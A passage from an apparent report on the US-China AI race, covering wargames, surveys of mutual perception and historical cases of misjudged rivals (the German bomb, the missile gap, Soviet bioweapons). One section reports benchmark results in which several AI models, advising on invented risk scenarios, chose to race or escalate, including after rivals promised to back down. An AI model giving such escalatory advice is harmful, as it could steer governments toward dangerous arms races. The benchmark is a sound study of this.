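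Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Three of the four researchers helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and they had completed standard notes for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. A game also has a last turn, after which nobody can punish cheating, whereas real governments usually expect to deal with each other again, at least until one is close to a decisive advantage.

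Exercises like this are better at finding possible dangers than at measuring how likely they are. Nobody delayed the final deployment in 43 games, but a real president or general secretary might, because a player who takes a reckless gamble risks losing only a game. But the results do give reason to doubt that knowing about a danger is enough to make people stop at the last moment, and reason to negotiate limits while the most powerful systems still seem some way off.

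### Language models as advisers

Language models can play these games thousands of times, but their choices matter here only if governments take advice from them. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) give that possibility as one reason for testing models in *GT-HARMBENCH*, since militaries already use AI. They gave 15 models 1,535 invented situations based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or build them quickly while a rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to build them quickly, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them.

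The same model usually played both sides. On average, the models reached the best joint outcome in 61 per cent of cases, but only 47 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas and 57 per cent in assurance games. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Developer | Best joint outcome in prisoner's dilemmas | Best joint outcome in assurance games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 98% | 70% |
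| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta (US) | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 9% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI (US) | 2% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | Alibaba (China) | 27% | 85% |
| Qwen3 30B | Alibaba (China) | 13% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 8% | 26% |

The three Chinese models rarely cooperated in prisoner's dilemmas, but Google's and xAI's models rarely did either. The differences among American models were much larger than any difference between the two countries' models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

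A model can score high and still give bad advice. One that always cooperates does very well against itself, but a government that followed its advice in a prisoner's dilemma would lose to a rival that raced. Low scores in assurance games are more worrying, because in those games both sides could avoid a race while doing what is best for themselves.

The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often. When they gave the models only the numbers, most models almost always raced in prisoner's dilemmas. An official who described the competition with China as a table of payoffs might therefore get more aggressive advice from the same model than one who described what an accident could do to people.

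Suggesting a trusted mediator who recommended a move to each side raised the rate of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. Promises were less reliable. In games of chicken, where each side wants the other to back down but the worst outcome comes if neither does, models often pressed ahead after hearing that their rival would give way. Collisions rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent when the players could exchange messages, and to 38 per cent when they could sign contracts.

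## Surveys of how Americans and Chinese judge each other

In 2016 Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek asked members of the public in China and the United States about two imagined military confrontations, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii. They found that people in both countries reason in the way that produces a security dilemma. Abbe (2026) explains in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, that respondents attributed their own side's actions to defence and the other side's to aggression. Chinese respondents also judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese ones.

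The researchers asked some respondents to think first about how the other side saw the situation. Americans who did this became more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own. Chinese respondents who did this became more willing to escalate after the United States backed down, because they saw backing down as weakness. If they reacted the same way to AI, an American slowdown might encourage China to speed up. But the scenarios involved armed forces, and nobody in them feared losing control of their own weapons.

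The answers are also ten years old. Abbe suspects that American opinion has since moved closer to Chinese opinion. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024, and opinion has softened a little since. In 2026, 27 per cent viewed China favourably, up from 14 per cent in 2023, and 71 per cent viewed it unfavourably. In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) question the common belief that Americans have agreed about China for the past decade.

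Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, looked for ways to reduce the suspicion. They ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023, and prompted respondents to consider things that theorists expect to calm such fears:

- it may be possible to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones
- the two economies depend on each other
- both countries have nuclear weapons
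- each side's precautions frighten the other

None of these prompts did much to reduce the sense of threat, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to end the AI race by explaining the security dilemma. But the experiments don't show that trade and treaties fail, because reading a prompt in a survey is very different from living with decades of trade or a working treaty. The first idea would probably help least with AI, because a model that can find weaknesses in a country's own power grid can also find them in a rival's.

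### Why imagining the rival's view can backfire

Kertzer and his colleagues used an exercise that psychologists call perspective-taking. It means working out what someone else sees, believes or wants, and it doesn't require sympathy. Abbe argues that it helps people find shared interests when they are cooperating, but draws their attention to the threat the other side poses when they are competing.

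One experiment she reviews shows this among students in China's Zhejiang province, who decided how much money to send to a partner. Taking the partner's perspective made them send more when the task was cooperative and less when it was competitive. In another, Canadians played several rounds of an arms race against an "enemy". Players who were good at perspective-taking won more for themselves, and pairs in which both players took the other's perspective had more peaceful outcomes. Pairs with more empathy, meaning concern for the other player, had less peaceful outcomes. Diplomats may therefore benefit more from taking a rival's perspective than from feeling concern for it.

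People may also try to see a rival's view and get it wrong. Landau-Wells (2024) tested this in *Effort versus accuracy* with questions about climate change and illegal immigration, put to 839 Americans. Half rated how much one of these issues threatened them in each of nine ways, such as physical harm or financial loss. The other half guessed how people who worried about the issue would answer. Landau-Wells counted a guess as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people plausibly give.

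People who thought the issue was dangerous guessed better than chance. Those who didn't were right no more often than if they had answered at random, although their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones. They seem to have been trying, but with the wrong idea of what worried people are like. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first didn't help, and shared party or ideology alone didn't explain the results.

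These were Americans guessing about other Americans, with no reason to deceive one another. Americans and Chinese should find it harder to guess about each other. An American official who considers export controls harmless may sincerely try to understand why they alarm Beijing and still fail. A Chinese official who thinks losing control of AI is far-fetched may likewise conclude that American warnings about it are a cover for something else.

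### Different biases in the two countries

Abbe thinks American and Chinese observers tend to make different mistakes. Americans usually explain behaviour by character, while East Asians give more weight to circumstances. An American with this habit might see a Chinese company's rushed release as proof of recklessness and overlook the pressure it faced because it was behind.

Americans are also more likely to assume that others see what they see. In one experiment, a "director" told students to move objects around a grid but could not see some of the objects. Of the American students, 65 per cent moved a wrong object or asked which one the director meant at least once, while only one Chinese student did. But a similar experiment found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese adults, so the difference may depend on the task.

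It is hard to use these habits to make predictions about the two governments. Much of the research used students, and some of the "East Asian" participants were Singaporean, Korean or Asian American. The general pattern also fits badly with the 2016 survey. Chinese respondents judged American intentions more harshly, though paying more attention to circumstances might be expected to make them more generous. People's existing beliefs about a particular rival may matter more than their usual way of thinking.

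Mirror-imaging, or assuming that others think as we do, can sometimes make guesses about them more accurate. American and British students overestimated how much Chinese students, whose values were quite similar to their own, valued the group over the individual. American adults guessed more accurately after researchers prompted them to think about what they had in common with a Chinese student. In another study, Americans said they wanted less military activity in the South China Sea but generally expected Chinese citizens to want China to escalate. Those who felt more similar to Chinese people tended to expect them to want restraint too.

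Abbe advises seeking out information about the rival's view and using it to test one's assumptions. By that standard, exchanges between people who know how the other country tests its AI models would be better than exercises where officials imagine being Chinese or American.

Other researchers have found more benefit in perspective-taking. *Patriotism or Pressure?*, a 2025 preprint that reanalyses survey data from both countries, finds that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation, but that nationalism predicts hawkish views more consistently, especially among people who think the other side is hostile. Casler and Groves, in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, found that seeing an issue from another country's point of view made Americans more supportive of international agreements, but that party loyalty weakened the effect. An agreement gives people something specific to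 consider, which may be why it brings out more goodwill than a military confrontation.

### Feeling strong and feeling threatened

*The Damocles Delusion* (Pomeroy, 2025) argues that feeling powerful makes people see more threats, because they rely more on instinct and existing beliefs. A big lead in AI might therefore not make a country feel safe.

Pomeroy asked people to imagine leading a country whose neighbour was, or might be, developing nuclear weapons. Everyone read that the neighbour had a 10 per cent chance of eventually using them to attack. The scenarios varied only in how strong the respondent's own country was and how likely it was to succeed in destroying the neighbour's nuclear sites.

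| | Beijing, 2021 | United States, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults surveyed | 880 | 1,434 |
| Stronger country | Much more powerful, 90% chance of a successful strike | Much more powerful, 90% chance |
| Compared with | Similar power, 10% chance | Much less powerful, 5% chance |
| Effect on perceived threat | +0.25 on a ten-point scale | +0.24 on a seven-point scale |
| Effect on support for a strike | +0.26 on a ten-point scale | +1.21 on a ten-point scale |

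The American threat question was about whether the neighbour had aggressive intentions. In Beijing, feeling powerful had a larger effect on people who believed that other countries often had aggressive intentions towards China.

The effects on perceived threat are small, but they contradict the usual expectation that strength makes people feel safe. The results on military strikes are less surprising. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of success has better reason to attack than someone with a 5 per cent chance, so the American result may reflect sensible calculation more than instinct.

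Pomeroy also reanalysed 2020 interviews with 245 members of the Russian elite. Those who thought Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. This is only a correlation, and trust in the government could explain it, because the government told Russians both that their country was strong again and that enemies surrounded it. Pomeroy controlled for membership of the ruling party, but people outside the party can trust the government too.

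If Pomeroy is right, the United States' lead in AI may make American officials more suspicious of China, and Chinese officials could grow more suspicious as their country catches up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader can pause more easily than a follower, but they assume that each side judges the danger correctly. A leader that exaggerates the threat from its rival may not pause even when it could.

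### How much Americans want to lead in AI

Two polls seem to differ on how much Americans care about American leadership in AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent of 2,000 people rated its importance at least 6 out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 per cent of 3,488 people called it extremely or very important.

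Most of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters asked the question and which answers they counted. Another 34 per cent of Pew's respondents called leadership "somewhat" important, which brings the total to 77 per cent. RAND counted everyone above the midpoint of its scale, and 37 per cent of its respondents chose 10, which meant "critical to U.S. national interest". Either poll could be cited to argue that the public demands victory or that it is lukewarm. RAND paid for its survey from its own income and philanthropic gifts, and the Pew Charitable Trusts are Pew Research Center's main funder.

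Neither result measures what Americans would give up to stay ahead. A person can want their country to lead and also want it to slow down, as Amodei does. Views also differ widely between groups. In Pew's survey, 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners called leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. The figure was 56 per cent among people aged 65 and over and 26 per cent among those under 30.

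RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and 38 per cent chose 10 out of 10. People who said they were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more or less worried about China. RAND concludes that the worry comes from general feelings about China, not from fears about AI. The worry is therefore poor evidence about Chinese AI safety, since most respondents were probably not judging how Chinese companies test their models.

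Many Americans also wrongly believe that China is ahead in AI, although American models still lead. In Pew's survey, 36 per cent thought China was more advanced and only 12 per cent thought the United States was, while 18 per cent called them equal and 33 per cent weren't sure. In a poll of more than 18,000 people by the consultancy Public First, clear majorities in 11 of 15 countries said China was ahead, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. People who believe their country is losing may be less patient with safety rules.

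Public First also asked people whose AI models they trusted. Respondents trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American models just behind. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Most people who distrusted American models still used them, so stated distrust is a weak guide to what people will do. Distrusting a model also doesn't necessarily mean thinking the government behind it is reckless, since people may be worried about who sees their data.

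### Whether Americans would trust China to keep a deal

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an American survey experiment published in 2019, suggests that many people want to compete and cooperate with China at the same time. Americans weakly agreed that their country should invest more in military AI to keep up with China. They also weakly agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated.

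Before answering, some respondents read one of three short news articles. One argued for staying ahead of China, one quoted Elon Musk on the danger of an arms race, and one quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The Hawking article also warned of a catastrophic war but had no such effect, so the result may have depended on the messenger or the wording. Because the survey tested three articles on two questions, the one clear result could also be partly due to chance.

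On average, the respondents saw a 48 per cent chance that the two countries could cooperate on making AI share human values, and a 40 per cent chance that they could cooperate on preventing surveillance that violates civil liberties. These numbers are fairly hopeful, but the question was whether cooperation was possible, not whether China would keep its word.

America's New Majority Project found that 74 per cent of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. The figure was 82 per cent among Republicans and 66 per cent among Democrats. The project divides voters into a "New Majority" and a "Left Minority" and advises readers on how to use its results, so it has a political purpose. Its summary gives no date or sample size. Asking about "the CCP" may also produce more distrust than asking about "China" would.

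The summary includes no matching question about whether the United States would comply, so we can't tell how much of the distrust is about China and how much is about governments or treaties in general. A questionnaire that asks only about China builds in the assumption that only China's compliance is in doubt. People who distrust a rival may still want a deal with it if inspectors can check what it does.

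The same poll shows how much mentioning China can change opinions about safety. At first, 66 per cent of respondents wanted to limit rapid AI development and 19 per cent wanted to allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50 per cent still wanted limits and 33 per cent wanted to go as fast as possible. Because the project asked the same people twice, with an argument for one side in between, some may have given the answer they thought the project wanted.

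### What people in China think

RAND, Pew, GovAI and America's New Majority Project asked only Americans, and The Next Web doesn't name China among the countries that Public First polled. These polls therefore have no Chinese figure to compare with the 74 per cent of Americans who distrust Beijing's word, and they don't cover Chinese officials or AI researchers. GovAI said in 2019 that it planned to survey Chinese respondents about cooperation on AI.

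Carnegie surveyed elites and the public in both countries in 2012, though not about AI. Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported little trust between the two countries, but only small minorities in any group called the other country an enemy. Most elites in both countries and most of the American public called it a competitor, which was also the most common answer among the Chinese public. Those results predate the export controls and the present AI race, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese officials think now.

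Chinese respondents may also avoid criticising their own government because they live under censorship, especially if they doubt that their answers are anonymous. They can safely express suspicion of the United States, so the gap that Kertzer and his colleagues found between the two publics may partly reflect what people feel free to say. This should matter less when researchers compare two randomly chosen groups of Chinese respondents, because both groups face the same pressure. Pomeroy's use of imaginary countries should also help.

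### From the public to the people who decide

Even a perfect survey of both publics wouldn't measure what their leaders think. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2013 that public and elite attitudes, especially in China, were having a growing influence on relations between the two countries. But Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out, and American voters rarely choose a president because of AI policy.

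Officials may also hold different views from the public. *Replication data for public and expert preferences in survey experiments* (2025) reports the results of giving the same experiment to State Department employees and ordinary Americans. The employees were more opposed to military action against other democracies and had stronger preferences about war and peace in general. China is not a democracy, so this doesn't show whether officials would be more or less willing than the public to trust it.

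American leaders may misjudge what their own voters will accept, too. Kertzer and other colleagues compared surveys of 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite with surveys of 13,687 members of the public, taken between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They also underestimated how much an international organisation's support could change people's minds. An official who drops an AI agreement because they think voters would reject it could be making the same mistake.

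## Historical cases: what states believed about rivals and what proved true

Opened archives, captured documents and defectors let historians compare what governments believed about a rival with what the rival was doing. The United States twice overestimated an enemy's weapons programme, first Germany's atomic bomb and then the Soviet missile force. It also for years underestimated the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

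### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in Berlin in late 1938. Physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would use the discovery to build a bomb. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, and he approved an atomic programme in October 1941. The fear among American scientists peaked in mid-1942, according to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015). That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that the Germans "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs would be ready.

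Compton had no intelligence about Germany's work. He assumed that German scientists knew as much as the Americans did and had started earlier. This was mirror-imaging, and it also helped his case for speeding up his own work. He was partly right, because the Germans had seen the same possibilities. But they were more pessimistic than the Americans about how hard and risky it would be to build a bomb.

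By the time Compton wrote, the German army had lost interest. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, describes how the stalled invasion of the Soviet Union strained the German economy. In December 1941 the official overseeing the research told the institutes that their work was justified only if it was certain to be useful "in the foreseeable future". Less than two weeks later the army decided to cut its funding for the project and hand it to a civilian research council. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, to discuss its future. Speer let the research continue but put his money into the V-2 rocket.

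Germany spent far less on its nuclear programme than the United States did. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, put its cost at about 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2. The Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars and employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

Historians still disagree about how close the race was. Walker, the leading historian of the German project, considers the two countries' work comparable until the summer of 1942. Popp and colleagues reply that German scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, so Germany had no bomb programme. They think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had started a large, well-organised project by about mid-1940, but that the chance of success was low. So the German bomb that scientists warned Roosevelt about in 1939 was unlikely but possible.

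The Americans were preparing for a German bomb that didn't exist, and Germany misjudged its rival too. Wellerstein notes that German officials thought it very unlikely that the Americans or anyone else would succeed in building one. Heisenberg did tell political leaders that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, but he used this to argue for continued research and did not promise a weapon in time to win the war. German intelligence apparently missed the American project, which employed nearly half a million people in all.

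### Why the work continued

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded, on good evidence, that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. It could easily follow Heisenberg's movements, and it saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require. In Britain, the physicist Rudolf Peierls had also read German scientific journals from the first few years of the war and found leading physicists still publishing on other subjects, which suggested that they weren't all working on a secret weapon.

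In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but wrote that reports of German uranium supplies and early scientific interest "must be explained away" before the Allies could disregard the danger. Two months later the physicist Robert Oppenheimer saw a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, but he warned that Germany might have published it as a deception.

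Both men had a point, because failing to find a secret programme doesn't prove that none exists. But if even signs of German weakness could be a trick, it is hard to see what evidence would have satisfied the Americans during the war. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers following the Allied armies, inspected captured documents and laboratories. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves apparently had some doubts until the Allies had seized the remaining German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945.

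By then the project, which began out of fear of a German lead, had other purposes. American officials had discussed Germany as a first target and apparently rejected it as early as May 1943, without the scientists knowing, according to IEER's *always the target*. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In April 1945 Groves told the Secretary of War that the weapon should end the war sooner and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons, according to his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945).

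Rotblat left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 because he no longer saw a German threat, and he was the only scientist to leave for that reason. He later said that some of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the theory worked, some because they hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

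In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) uses this history to warn people working on AI, arguing that the scientists' mistaken belief in a race brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. Without that belief, the bomb might have arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, when the prospects for international control could have been better. This is speculative, since another government might have built the bomb first in the meantime. A reader also objected that Belfield was judging with hindsight, and that American leaders were right to act when the alternative might have been a Nazi monopoly. Belfield agreed that starting the bomb program was arguably right.

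Belfield's case is stronger for 1944 than for 1939. Planning for the worst made sense when the Allies knew little and a German bomb would have been a disaster. But they had never decided what evidence would allow them to stop. Belfield partly blames secrecy, because security officials forbade Rotblat to explain why he was leaving. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since Wellerstein finds that the scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, seem to have realised by the end of 1944 that Germany would not be the target.

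### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By the summer of 1958 the US Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, possibly sooner. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, feared that these missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the country unable to retaliate. He and a young colleague didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect.

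The evidence for this "missile gap" was thin. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper accepted this as fact that June. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA, finds that little else supported the estimates apart from a few test flights and rough guesses about what Soviet factories could make. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile threat, produced the highest figures. The Army's and Navy's figures were much lower but still proved too high.

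Better evidence arrived slowly. President Eisenhower stopped U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona spy satellite took more usable photographs of the country than all the U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September 1961 the intelligence agencies had sharply reduced their estimate, as the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) shows.

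| Source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 | |
| Air Force, 1960 | About 200 | |
| Most agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

Ellsberg later remembered the new estimate as "exactly four" missiles, a figure that Belfield repeats. The document is less precise because satellites had covered only a little over half of the areas most likely to contain missiles. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, found that the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM on only four launchers at one site, not counting those at the test range. The United States had about 40 operational ICBMs in 1961, so the missile gap was in its favour.

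The Air Force justified its higher figure partly by arguing that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial missile force. Where it lacked evidence about the rival's weapons, it relied on a judgement about the rival's character. A commentator would make the same kind of inference by concluding that a Chinese laboratory must be careless because its government is aggressive.

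Ellsberg drew the opposite conclusion about Soviet character. Khrushchev could have built far more missiles between 1959 and 1962, the only years when they might have let him disarm the United States, but he chose not to. Ellsberg thought this almost destroyed the idea that the Soviets were bent on world conquest. The intelligence agencies were more cautious and thought Soviet leaders still wanted several hundred ICBMs, but had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for a better one.

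The agencies' explanation fits later events better. By mid-1964 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had more than 200 ICBM launchers, nearly all for newer missiles. Belfield's statement that the Soviets decided in 1958 against an ICBM build-up is therefore true only of the first model. In 1961 the Soviets also had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. Americans had exaggerated the threat to their own territory, but their allies did face a large Soviet missile force. The delay is still evidence about Soviet intentions, because a government planning an early surprise attack would probably have accepted a clumsy missile rather than wait for a better one.

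### What the missile gap left behind

John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that within three or four weeks of taking office he found that the gap was in the United States' favour. Yet the United States kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs as well as other missiles on land and at sea.

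It is hard to say how much of this build-up the false alarm caused. Belfield suggests that fear of a gap brought forward large ICBM forces by about five years. The new estimate gave Washington another reason to continue, because it predicted a steep rise in Soviet missiles from late 1962. The later Soviet build-up may have confirmed that prediction or been a response to the American missiles. Both can be true in a security dilemma, and missile counts alone can't show which mattered more.

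Correcting the mistake also carried risks. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, gave a speech that showed Moscow that Washington knew about Soviet weakness. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany, and Belfield argues that the speech looked like a deliberate humiliation and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. He is less convincing when he presents the largest nuclear test in history, on 30 October, as an immediate response, because Khrushchev had announced that test four days before Gilpatric spoke.

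Khrushchev's boasts helped to create the American missile programme that left the Soviet Union far behind. An AI company or government that exaggerates its progress to impress investors or deter a rival could provoke a similar response.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country then destroyed its stocks. His advisers thought these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, which made it easier for the United States to accept the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

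The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s it built Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that openly made medicines and vaccines while secretly developing weapons. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Because much of its equipment also had peaceful uses, a satellite photograph of a factory revealed much less than one of a missile base.

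In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident and raised the matter in 1980, but they couldn't visit the site. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged Nixon to give up biological weapons, found the meat story plausible after meeting Soviet doctors in the 1980s. People can catch anthrax from infected meat, and the region had a history of the disease in livestock.

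The Soviet story lost credibility after people inside the system began to talk. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson then took a team of researchers to the city, where they interviewed survivors and the families of the dead. They found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day, which pointed to an airborne leak.

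The violation had lasted about 20 years. Western governments had been suspicious of Moscow, but what Pasechnik described went far beyond their suspicions.

### What Soviet officials believed about America

Some people in the Soviet programme thought the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no active programme.

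Belfield therefore counts the Soviet programme as another mistaken race. He writes that Moscow believed the Americans were ahead in genetics, assumed they would break the convention, and cheated at least partly in response. If he is right, Soviet officials were too suspicious of a rival that had disarmed, and Western governments underestimated the violation that this suspicion helped to cause.

American deception may have made the Soviet suspicion worse. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to make Soviet military intelligence believe that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. The evidence is firmer for a similar operation that passed false information about nerve gas. If Garthoff is right, the FBI was encouraging a fear that another part of the American government was trying to end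 by disarming.

The deception probably did little to cause the Soviet violation, though it may have made it easier for supporters of the programme to dismiss Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, long before the reported operation. In the early 1970s it also had scientists who wanted money for modern biology and officers who wanted new weapons. Nobody has published a Soviet document showing that the false reports changed the leadership's decision. Former participants also have a motive to say they believed America was cheating, because that makes their own work look defensive.

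Belfield adds that the two countries' decisions became self-reinforcing. In the Soviet Union, a growing network of officials and institutes had a stake in the programme and could lobby for it, while Nixon's decision broke up the equivalent group in the United States. Even so, a Senate investigation revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small quantity of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. This breach was tiny compared with Biopreparat, but a Soviet analyst could have cited it as proof that a president's public promise didn't bind the whole American government.

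### The costs of being wrong

The two false alarms did large and visible harm by contributing to the early arrival of nuclear weapons and to a missile build-up that continued after the original reason for it had disappeared. The missed violation killed people in Sverdlovsk and left other countries poorly prepared for diseases that Soviet scientists were turning into weapons. The Soviet Union never used those weapons in a war against the West, so the known harm was much smaller than the danger. Suspicion did more damage in these cases, but a single biological attack could have reversed the comparison.

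Belfield worries that AI researchers will come to believe in an "AGI gap" and support a crash programme against a rival that isn't running one. He advises them to find out first whether the rival is racing, for example by watching its spending and use of computing power and checking whether its leading scientists have stopped publishing. Peierls's reading of German journals shows that such checks can work. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on superintelligence, which is a reason to take Belfield's warning seriously.

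The biological case shows the limits of this advice. A bomb programme as large as America's needed huge factories, and ICBMs needed launch sites, so the absence of these facilities was evidence that a rival didn't have the weapons. Biopreparat could hide its weapons work in institutes that also did real civilian work. AI resembles both. Training a frontier model requires a large data centre, which is hard to hide, but the building looks much the same whether the model is for customer service or for planning attacks. Outsiders may therefore be able to judge how much computing power a rival has without knowing what the rival is using it for or how carefully.

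### Beyond the famous cases

Three cases can't show whether states usually overestimate or underestimate their rivals. Belfield conceded this when a reader criticised his choice of examples, and said he meant them as cautionary tales. He also mentions an error in the other direction, when American intelligence expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb. They tested one in 1949, four years after the United States.

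The way secrets come out distorts the sample further. Historians can expose a false alarm once a rival's archives open, but a well-hidden violation may never come to light. Cases where a state feared its rival and nothing happened also get less attention. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares that period with America's current lead in AI. He calls the earlier restraint striking, but sees much less sign of it in Washington now and thinks Beijing has good reason to feel insecure.

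Records of treaty compliance offer a broader sample. About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires those without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has found six of them, about 3 per cent of members, in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. But most members probably never wanted a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence of how a country would behave if it had a strong reason to cheat. The figure also leaves out undiscovered violations. Iraq admitted inspectors to its declared sites in the 1980s while working on a bomb elsewhere.

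The Soviet Union's other arms agreements of 1972 make a closer comparison. A month after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to limit their long-range missile launchers and their missile defences. Each could monitor the other by satellite. The Soviets mostly kept to the launcher limits, but they broke the treaty on missile defences by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. The United States detected it by satellite in 1983, and the Soviets admitted the violation in 1989.

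The same leadership signed all three agreements, so its general trustworthiness can't explain why it broke the one that couldn't be verified on by far the largest scale. The chance of getting caught is a plausible explanation, although the agreements also differed in how much they required Moscow to give up. The United States and China have no similar record because they have never signed a treaty limiting each other's weapons.

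## Historical cases: how states handled dangerous technology themselves

A government that keeps its treaties may still be careless with its own weapons, reactors and rockets. Records of accidents and near-accidents show what officials knew about a danger beforehand, how quickly they dealt with it and how long they hid it. The American records are by far the fullest, so the United States may look worse than a more secretive country that behaved no better.

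### American nuclear weapons

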